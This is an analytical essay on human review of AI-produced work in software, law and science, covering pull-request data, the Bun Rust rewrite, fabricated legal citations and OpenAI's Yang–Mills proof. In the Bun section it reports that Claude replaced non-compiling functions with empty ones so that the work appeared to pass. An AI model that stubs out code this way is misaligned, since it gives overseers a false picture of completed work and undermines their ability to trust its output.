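Repeated tests of the reviewers would show how fast their skill fades, but only if the tests are large enough. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of the squared score is about 0.8, while the intermediate organisation would lose only about 0.37 in one period without practice or training. The organisation would need more cases, longer intervals between tests or results pooled across many people. Tests with planted errors also cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

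The Polish data cannot provide such a score because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. Gan and Gan suggest introducing a tool to different teams in random order and testing everyone without it at regular intervals, to separate lost skill from the effects of a busy winter. Randomly assigning some teams extra training would show whether practice prevents the decline.

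## Software: reviewing code that AI writes

Software companies keep better records of checking than the Polish colonoscopy centres did. Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can comment on before it becomes part of the program. The pull request records who reviewed the change and what they wrote.

Suppose a programmer adds discount codes to an online shop. An automated test can place a $100 order with a 10% code and check that the total is $90. A reviewer also considers cases that no test covers, such as a customer who enters the code twice or uses it to buy a gift card, and looks for security holes and code that the next programmer will not understand. If an AI system wrote both the code and the test, both may contain the same mistake, and the test will then pass even though the code is wrong. A change can also pass the tests for its own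 part of a program but break something elsewhere. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) gives the examples of compatibility with older versions, auditability and limits on speed.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI, and the company did not limit their spending on the tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

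At the company studied, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. The researchers estimate that using AI raised a developer's output by about 46%, compared with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so they cannot tell how much of it AI caused.

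The number of pull requests across the company more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have approved it as a formality, and the records don't show which.

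Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those with the AI label received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The thinner review is therefore more likely to be caused by the volume of work than by automation bias.

The same thing has happened at organisations that develop AI or run large AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 of them and finds that pull requests with traces of AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for these pull requests and to 46% for the others. Some of the others probably contain AI code that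 left no trace. If AI writes longer code, comments per line would fall somewhat even with equally careful reviewers.

### Whether reverts measure quality

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly at the company with the target. Within two weeks of an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

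The number of reverts is weak evidence about damage that appears slowly, because programmers revert a change only if somebody notices the fault and undoing the change is easier than repairing it. If a shop's software wrongly applies discounts to gift cards, the shop may lose money for months, and a programmer will then probably patch the code instead of reverting the change. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. If fewer people read code carefully, the number of reverts could even fall, because fewer faults would be noticed.

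He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without the company's list of reported bugs, they could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Experts could measure quality better by examining a random sample of merged changes in depth, without knowing who or what wrote them.

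The loss of human review may also matter less than the table suggests if reviewers never caught many bugs. Researchers disagree about whether they did. He and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and others titled *Code reviews do not find bugs*.

### Experience and the ability to find faults

He and colleagues cite research in which the people able to evaluate, debug and check AI output were still mostly experienced developers, and access to AI widened the gap between them and less experienced developers. Another study they cite found that the added output leaves maintenance to a shrinking number of experienced reviewers. Both findings fit with Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which people who had learned a library with AI did worst on debugging questions.

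A trial by the evaluation group METR shows what experienced people contribute. Rohde recounts that open-source developers working on their own large projects accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and complained that it overlooked requirements such as compatibility with older versions. They were 19% slower with AI but believed they were faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, which are now far behind current ones, and had no novices for comparison.

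Output figures do not measure how well people can check code. In the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised the output of engineers below senior level by about 27% and that of senior engineers by 42%, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The output of managers, many of whom had written little code before, rose by 86%. To learn whether these people could find faults, the company would have to give them a test with planted errors, like Gan and Gan's.

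Reviewers increasingly use AI to check code too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of developers surveyed had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% had let it write review comments on its own. In the same survey, 89% said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. But a reviewer who relies on an AI's explanation of a change may miss whatever the AI misunderstood, especially if the same model wrote the code.

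### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Anthropic bought Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the change added just over a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read them all, more than a year of full-time work.

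Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains how he checked it instead.

| Check | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Types and rules on memory use | About 16,000 errors, which Claude fixed |
| Test suite | About 60,000 tests of Bun's behaviour | Failures in 972 test files at first, and none by the time of the merge |
| Two Claude reviewers per change | The change alone, which they had to assume was wrong | Many bugs that compiled and looked plausible, such as freeing memory that another library was still using |
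| Sumner | The translation guide, the reviewers' work and part of the code | Claude had replaced functions that would not compile with empty ones |

When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions and let Claude redo the work. After finding the empty functions, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He also confirmed that the tests were running, because a skipped test cannot fail.

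By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all already fixed. The tests and both AI reviewers had missed them. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a debugging check. Zig runs such a step in every version of the program, but Rust removes it from the version that users get. The Zig and Rust code looked almost the same, and the Rust code worked in the developers' version. The rewrite also fixed 128 bugs in the old Bun. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new Bun since June, which the programmer Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the tool.

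GitHub took a more conventional approach to rebuilding the software that runs its Copilot agent. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub moved the software to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, using automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. The work went through 128 pull requests, averaging about 6,250 lines each. Reading all of it at 400 lines an hour would have taken more than three people working full time for the whole 14.5 weeks.

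Before AI, a rewrite that a team expected to take nine months could take over two years, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software engineering researcher Arie van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a system of several million lines in months. The Bun rewrite shows that this is possible for half a million lines under very good conditions. The old program already defined most of what the new one should do, and the tests did not depend on the programming language. Sumner had also written the first version of Bun by hand, which helped him recognise a bad translation. Many old COBOL systems have neither such tests nor their original authors.

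### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification could replace part of this checking. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails.

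Such a test covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, however many it tries. Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 MB at 239 of the places where these tests call the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each of those inputs, the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

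Nobody has to read the 180 million lines of proof, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step. For this reason Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Attempting a proof also exposes faults. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

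A library with such a proof can still do the wrong thing, like the payment program that never crashes but sends money to the wrong account. The project could generate its property statements automatically from the existing tests because almost nobody wants a program to crash. Stronger statements need another source, such as a published standard. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression method, follows its published standard, as OpenNET also reports. But no standard specifies whether a shop's discount code should apply to gift cards, so somebody has to think of the question and know enough about the business to answer it.

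A proof also depends on a model of the machine. These proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V chips, but x86 chips are much more widely used and harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a complete Linux program on x86. Zellic's researchers used AI models guided by human experts.

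Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove and how to model the program. They work at Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise. In their example, the head of Claude Code had an AI restate a software library in a language for proofs, which led to 16 pull requests fixing real bugs. That still did not prove the library correct, because a proof applies only to the model of the program and the property that a person or an AI has written down. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

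In some kinds of work, people can define correctness once and apply the definition to any number of programs. Theorem's *lf-lean* gives translation as an example, since the new program should do whatever the old one did. The Bun and Copilot rewrites were also translations, so future projects like them may need far less human checking. New features are harder to specify, and they make up much of what AI now writes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, feature pull requests per developer roughly doubled.

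### Whether there will be enough maintainers

Rohde argues that AI output hides a loss of skill. Managers see working code, conclude that they need fewer people, and hire fewer juniors. The shortage becomes visible only when something unusual breaks and few people understand the system. The argument is conceptual and adds no new data. It also relies partly on studies of older tools, including the METR trial, so it probably understates how much of the work AI can now do.

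The strongest reply is that AI will also maintain the code it writes, and on the Bun project it already does some of this. A program continually tests how Bun reads files and sends any bugs it finds to Claude, which writes a fix for a person to review. By July the program had run 100 billion tests, which led to about 15 pull requests, few enough for one experienced engineer to check easily. If more maintenance worked this way, a company could manage with far fewer experts. In a controlled experiment, developers also had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

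The reply is less convincing for old systems. At the company in the study, AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. As with COBOL, the maintainers of old code are also the hardest to replace. AI review is also not fully independent. The reviewers on the Bun project were separate copies of Claude, and the 19 faults show that misleading code could get past the writer and both reviewers.

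A company that still wants to train maintainers could pair each junior engineer with a senior one. The junior would review an AI-written change without using AI and note any faults before the senior reviewed it, and the two would then compare findings. This would give the junior practice at checking code and the company a record of whether the junior was improving.

Senior engineers may have time to teach. If AI raises a senior engineer's output by 42%, they could spend a tenth of their time teaching and still produce about 28% more than before. The figures from He and colleagues also imply that the average developer received human comments on about nine pull requests a month in April 2026, up from about eight before the target. The total amount of feedback therefore does not seem to have fallen, although juniors may be getting less of it, and comments on code that AI wrote may teach them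 less. But teaching does not add to a count of merged pull requests, so a company with such a target would have to credit seniors for it separately.

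## Law: signing for work that AI produced

A lawyer who signs a court filing answers for it personally, while a programmer who approves a faulty change seldom does. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer certifies by signing that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the filing. The lawyer cannot hand this duty to a colleague. In many federal courts, honest ignorance is no defence if a competent lawyer would have checked. The appeals court that covers New York is more lenient when a judge raises a possible violation unprompted, and requires a finding of bad faith.

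The best-known early case about AI is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline in New York. One lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and another signed the brief, which cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge Kevin Castel found bad faith. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, according to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*.

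### Five signatures and no check

Two years later, five lawyers signed two briefs with the same kind of error. The US District Court for the District of Kansas described what each of them had done in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026). Lexos had sued Overstock over patents on changing the image of a cursor on a website. Overstock asked the court to exclude the testimony of Lexos's technical expert, who had used an incomplete definition of "cursor image".

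Sandeep Seth, a patent lawyer with more than thirty years of practice, wrote the reply. He asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, and later asked it to play a judge and write an order denying Overstock's request. He pasted the results into the brief without checking them or telling anyone where they came from. Some of the text also went into a second brief. He was caring for dying relatives at the time, though the judge noted that he could have asked for more time or for help.

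| Lawyer | Part in the briefs | Penalty besides a public reprimand |
|---|---|---|
| Seth, working alongside a Texas firm | Wrote the faulty passages | $5,000, loss of permission to appear in that court, and orders to report himself to disciplinary authorities and set up checks |
| Head of the Texas firm, leading the case | Read neither brief | $3,000 and an order to set up checks |
| Senior counsel at the Texas firm | Read neither brief and was abroad when they were filed | $3,000 |
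| Associate at the Texas firm | Drafted other passages and made minor edits to Seth's | None |
| Local counsel in Kansas | Read both on the day they were due but checked no citations | $1,000 |

The judge counted eleven misstatements of authority. One was *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, whose case number belonged to a Social Security appeal she had handled. Overstock's lawyers found the errors and listed them in their next filing, but the judge noticed the problem only several months later. She let Lexos file a version with the bad material removed but not replaced. That left three case citations, none specific to the dispute, so the client lost most of its legal support through a mistake it had not known about.

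The Texas firm had banned AI for court documents, but the ban did not help because Seth worked outside the firm and nobody inside it checked what he sent. The judge objected to Seth using a tool he did not understand and to nobody verifying the output, rather than to the use of AI itself.

### What the count of cases measures

Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 such cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), published by the nonprofit Free Law Project.

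The database counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that someone had relied on material an AI system invented. It generally leaves out mere allegations, although Charlotin includes some cases where the use of AI was never confirmed. It also leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that the court did not discuss. One decision may cover several filings, as in the Lexos case. The Law Gazette reports that 1,115 of the 1,598 cases in the database on 9 June were American. Part of the reason is that American court records are easier to search.

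The number of cases has been falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin credits better AI for most of the decline and does not consider invented citations a major problem. Some of the decline may disappear as more decisions are added to the database. It grew by 736 cases between 9 June and 23 November but lists only 493 from July onwards, so Charlotin seems to add many decisions late. Decisions also come after the filings they concern, seven months later in the Lexos case, so the 2026 figures partly reflect the tools and habits of 2025.

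Still, the fall is probably real. In a sample of 1,600 federal complaints, the share with text that a detector attributed to AI rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026 (Williams, 2026, *From Process to Evidence*). If the use of AI grew while the number of cases fell, the rate of exposed fabrications per use of AI must have fallen faster than the count.

But citation accuracy has not improved steadily. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which gives the person checking more to do.

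### Errors a search can find and errors that need a lawyer

A clerk with no legal training could have caught the false citation to *Hockett* by looking up its case number. Catching other mistakes in the same brief required more knowledge, and the most serious kind of mistake can't be detected from the text.

| Error | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Hockett v. City of Topeka* | A citation search |
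| Invented quotation | Words attributed to a real decision that does not contain them | A search of the decision's text |
| Real case, wrong meaning | A decision cited for a rule it does not support | Reading the decision with some knowledge of the field |
| Overturned case | A decision that a higher court has set aside | A database that tracks later rulings |
| Missing authority or needless concession | A leading case left out, or a point given away | A lawyer who knows the field and the client |

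The Lexos brief cited a real appeals court decision, *Liquid Dynamics*, to show that judges may admit an expert who relied on a partly wrong definition. In one passage, the court says that a complaint about an expert's parameters affects only the weight of the testimony. But in a footnote, it upholds the exclusion of expert evidence because that evidence rested on a wrong reading of the patent. A hurried reader could find the first passage and conclude that the citation was sound.

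A patent lawyer who has written twenty briefs on excluding expert witnesses knows which court decisions to expect and may notice at once that one is missing. Williams therefore goes a little too far in arguing that reviewing a draft cannot reveal what it omits, because nothing in the text points to the gap, and that the only remedy is to redo the work. Knowing what to expect is a large part of what experience adds to checking, and someone who has only reviewed finished drafts may not acquire that knowledge.

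The strongest models still make errors of this kind, and a brief that contains them can pass every citation check. Hicks cites a test by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, in which these models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

Software can take over much of the simpler checking. Free Law Project's tool compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. AI checkers do less well on details. With access to search tools, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors that Liu and colleagues had planted in excerpts from briefs, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its combined accuracy score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, each of which somebody has to clear by hand. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested newer models and found much the same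 weakness: they caught 93% to 100% of the easy errors, but when only the page was wrong, they caught just 37% to 61% of errors in court opinions. A junior lawyer with the decision open can easily spot a wrong page number, so some of the errors that software misses don't need an expert.

### How the work of junior lawyers is changing

In a 2026 survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates, the students whom law firms try out before hiring, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Hiring figures are mixed: graduates of 2025 found legal jobs at a record rate, but the largest firms cut their intake. Harvey writes the assignments in its benchmark as a partner would give them to an associate. This shows that the company wants its product to do associates' work, but not how many associates its customers have stopped hiring.

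Document review, in which lawyers search a company's files for anything relevant to a case, changed before generative AI arrived. Software now sorts the files, and lawyers can measure its accuracy because the collection is fixed. If they read 1,000 randomly chosen files that the software rejected and find ten relevant ones, they can estimate that about 1% of all the rejected files are relevant. Juniors may therefore read a thousand documents where they once read a hundred thousand. Williams points out that lawyers can't test a generated brief this way, because there is no fixed set of correct sentences to sample from. Juniors now get less training from document review, but checking generated briefs takes broader knowledge than sorting files did.

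Firms are responding unevenly. In a 2025 survey that Williams cites, nearly half of the law firm respondents had no AI policy, and most had received no training in generative AI. Ropes & Gray, a large American firm, announced that year that first-year associates could count up to 400 hours of AI training and experimentation towards their annual target of 1,900 billable hours. At the $400 to $600 an hour in Garicano's example, billing clients for 400 hours would bring in $160,000 to $240,000 per associate. So at least one firm is willing to pay for some training that clients used to pay for, although learning to use AI is different from learning patent law.

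Training people to use AI tools does not guarantee that they will check the output. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had written rules for using AI and had trained over 200 staff. When he learned that his brief contained invented quotations, he deleted only the quotation marks, so the brief still misdescribed the court decisions. The court fined him $2,500.

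Law students may learn to check AI's work by being misled by it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. But the students were describing their own habits, and the explanation could be that careful students are more likely to discover fabrications. Some law schools, including Berkeley, now bar AI from most coursework, which at least preserves a period of practice without it.

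### The moral crumple zone

The Kansas judge punished each lawyer according to their part in the mistake. People do not always assign blame so carefully when an automated system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the failure takes the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation.

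One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, which made the aircraft stall, and they needed to lower it to recover. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted, so the correct action appeared to be a mistake. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. The French investigators listed several causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

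A negligent person could have taken reasonable care and failed to, whereas a person in a moral crumple zone is blamed out of proportion to the control they had. Both can be present at once, as with the pilots, who did make a serious error. Seth's case is mostly negligence, because he chose the tool, knew where the citations came from and could have looked them up. The associate was closer to a crumple zone. He had signed the briefs, but his superiors had not asked him to question a lawyer with thirty years of experience. The judge called his position untenable and put the penalties on the people above him.

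Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but her argument raises the question of what the makers of a tool owe. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) treats false output as a foreseeable engineering risk, which would make it harder for a developer to blame the user for each fabrication. Foreseeability also weakens the signer's position, because by 2025 a lawyer could foresee invented cases as easily as an engineer could.

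### A test for nominal sign-off

A signature is a real check only if the signer has the skill to recognise the errors that matter and enough time to look for them. The signer also needs the information the work was based on, including which parts AI produced, and the authority to stop or change the work. If any of these conditions is missing, the signature is not a real check on the errors that condition would have exposed.

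| | Seth | Junior told to check a partner's AI draft | Insurance doctor approving denials in bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Yes | For citations, but often not for strategy | Probably, within the doctor's specialty |
| Time | Yes, if he had asked for an extension | Depends on the partner | No |
| Information | Yes | Only with the client's file and an account of how AI was used | No, if the doctor never opens the patient's file |
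| Authority | Yes | Weak | On paper |

Seth meets all four conditions but still did not check the work. The test identifies who could have caught an error, whether or not they tried. It is most useful for deciding whether punishing the signer makes sense.

A junior in the second column can usefully check citations. The judge pointed out that the associate in Kansas would have found many of the errors if he had looked. But a first-year lawyer may not see that an argument concedes too much, and one who does has to tell the person who decides on promotions. The partner could make the check meaningful by letting the junior hold back a filing until someone answers their questions, and by leaving judgments about strategy to an experienced colleague. Gan and Gan's method of planting known errors would show which kinds the junior can find.

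Courts do not agree on how much a lack of time excuses. The Kansas local counsel received the briefs on the day they were due and still had to pay $1,000. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case sanctioned two lawyers but spared the local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. The Kansas judge told lawyers who had not reviewed the briefs that they did not have to sign. This is fair to a senior lawyer with other clients, but much less fair to an employee who could lose their job by refusing.

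The insurance example comes from a 2023 ProPublica investigation, which reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged treatments that did not match the insurer's list of approved reasons for them, and the doctors signed off the rejections in batches. At that speed, 300,000 requests take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna replied that the system was simple code matching without AI, and that it covered low-cost care patients had already received. Even so, no doctor can examine a case in 1.2 seconds, so more training would not have made these sign-offs real checks. Nor would it help a doctor who approved an advanced AI system's denials at that pace.

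### When personal liability keeps checkers skilled

There is a good argument for holding the signer liable anyway. Someone who has to pay for mistakes has a reason to check the work, to demand enough time to do so and to keep people who know what to look for. A firm that could blame its software would have less reason to do any of this.

Fines are only part of that reason. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes three hours and costs $1,200. A $5,000 fine makes the check worthwhile only if the chance of being caught with an invented citation is above 24%. Some penalties are much higher. A New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, as Law360 reports in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Damage to a lawyer's reputation may cost even more. Liu and colleagues note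 that judges have raised penalties because lighter ones did not deter people.

Liability also works only when someone discovers the error. In court, the opposing lawyers are paid to find errors, and Overstock's lawyers did. Nobody is paid to look for them when a lawyer drafts a contract or gives private advice, and a missing clause may do no harm for years. Liability works even less well for insurance denials, because the patient bears the cost of a wrong denial and has to contest it. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal. An insurer that pays nothing for most of its mistakes has little reason to buy 25,000 hours of doctors' time.

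A citation checker and a careful clerk can prevent most invented cases, so liability for them also gives a firm little reason to keep experienced lawyers. The firm would have a stronger reason only if it also lost money over bad arguments and missed authorities. Malpractice claims and departing clients cause some of those losses, but slowly, and a client may never learn that a better argument existed.

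The incentive to train reviewers is weaker than the incentive to check AI work. A partner who plans to retire in five years gains little from an associate who will need eight years to become a reliable reviewer. The firm will still need reviewers then, so it has more reason to pay for the training if it shares the liability. In the case Brinsa describes, the court made the lawyer pay, not the firm. The Kansas judge also fined individuals, but she ordered the head of the Texas firm to set up procedures for everyone in it as well.

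## Mathematics and science: doctoral students and the checking of AI results

Doctoral students, much like a law firm's associates, exchange work for training. A student spends several years on a small stipend, working on problems that a supervisor chooses and learning to tell a sound result from a doubtful one. The supervisor gets experiments, calculations and papers. The information scientist Vincent Larivière found in 2012 that doctoral students had contributed to about a third of the research papers published in Quebec. If universities admit fewer students, research will have fewer workers immediately and fewer experienced referees about a decade later.

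In theoretical physics, a student's first problem is often a long calculation that the supervisor expects to succeed. AI can now do most such calculations. Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 small unpublished results, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right, at under $3 per correct answer, according to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. By comparison, a student on $40,000 a year costs about $170 per working day. Another physicist reported that Claude took ten hours to reproduce the core of his thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages by hand. A supervisor who only wants the answer therefore has little reason to give the problem to a student.

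Raju's test also exposed mistakes by the experts. Astra at first scored nearly 90% against the answers they had supplied. When the organisers showed it those answers and asked where it had gone wrong, it instead pointed out subtle errors in the experts' work. About one in ten of their answers must have been wrong. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of them, now runs an old paper through Astra every day, and it comments on nearly every paper.

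Physicists at Yale found a similar problem in leading AI benchmarks. Published scores suggested that the best models still failed at least half of the graduate-level physics questions. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes how Yale faculty and graduate researchers regraded the answers and concluded that the evaluations were broken and the models were close to the maximum score. AI can evidently check experts as well as be checked by them, but in both cases people who knew the physics had to decide which answer was right.

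### Doctoral admissions, budgets and AI

Raju has stopped taking new doctoral students for now, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026). His decision is a direct sign that AI may reduce doctoral intake, but he is only one professor.

American universities have cut places too, mainly for lack of money. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation offered 1,000 new graduate fellowships, about half as many as the year before, and it added 500 in June. That October, *The Harvard Crimson* reported that Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences would cut doctoral places in science by more than 75% for two years. The dean had cited uncertain research funding and a higher tax on the university's endowment. Both decisions came well before a model solved Raju's problems, so they are weak evidence about the effect of AI.

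Admissions data broken down by field and country could show whether budget cuts or AI is reducing the number of doctoral places. If budget cuts are the cause, places should fall most in laboratory sciences, which depend on large grants, and return when the money does. If AI is the cause, places should fall first in mathematics and theoretical physics, including in countries where research budgets have not changed, and new grants might not bring them back. The causes can also reinforce each other, since a dean who has to save money may find it easier to cut places in a field where AI does the calculations.

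How long the cut lasts affects the supply of experts more than its cause does. A two-year cut removes two cohorts. If supervisors permanently stop needing students for calculations, each later cohort will be smaller too, unless universities fund students to educate them rather than for their labour.

### OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954 (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026), and physicists use it to describe the strong force inside atomic nuclei. Nobody had shown that the quantum version makes mathematical sense in four-dimensional spacetime. Doing so is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Most physicists had already assumed that the theory exists.

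OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for them. The Yang–Mills committee had five physicists and mathematicians: David Gross (chair), Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills prize problem, are both in their eighties.

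OpenAI's proof consisted of a 1,147-page written argument and a version whose steps the proof checker Lean could verify. The committee still had to check whether the theorem proved was the one OpenAI had announced. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early November the committee was comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

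In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explain that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem of this kind is a claim that some theory has certain properties. If a simpler theory also has them, the proof can be correct and still establish much less than it seems to. For example, a theory of particles that never affect one another satisfies many of the standard requirements for a quantum theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

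| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI announces the result |
| 3 November | The committee is checking definitions and hopes to release the Lean proof a week later |
| 10 November | The committee releases the Lean proof but still holds back part of the material |
| 25 November | The committee has finished checking the first submission and releases everything else, marked as unassessed |

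Checking the first submission therefore took no more than 30 days, which is fast for such an important problem. Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that mathematicians still found the wait frustrating. The committee defended a short delay because it had found shortcomings, but it gave up on delaying releases until physicists could agree on a policy. It has since received several other submissions on the same problem and cannot promise to review them all, but it plans to recruit more experts.

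The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean could not have detected this, because a proof is just as valid without its references. To notice the problem, a reader has to know the literature well enough to recognise an uncited idea. Credit also affects the supply of experts, because young researchers need it to get their next job.

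An earlier dispute, over OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, gave researchers another reason to worry about credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a colleague had put their drafts on the problem into OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the drafts and got no answer, Smithsonian Magazine reports. He made no accusation, and OpenAI denies that its researchers or AI agents saw the work in advance.

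### What a proof checker leaves to people

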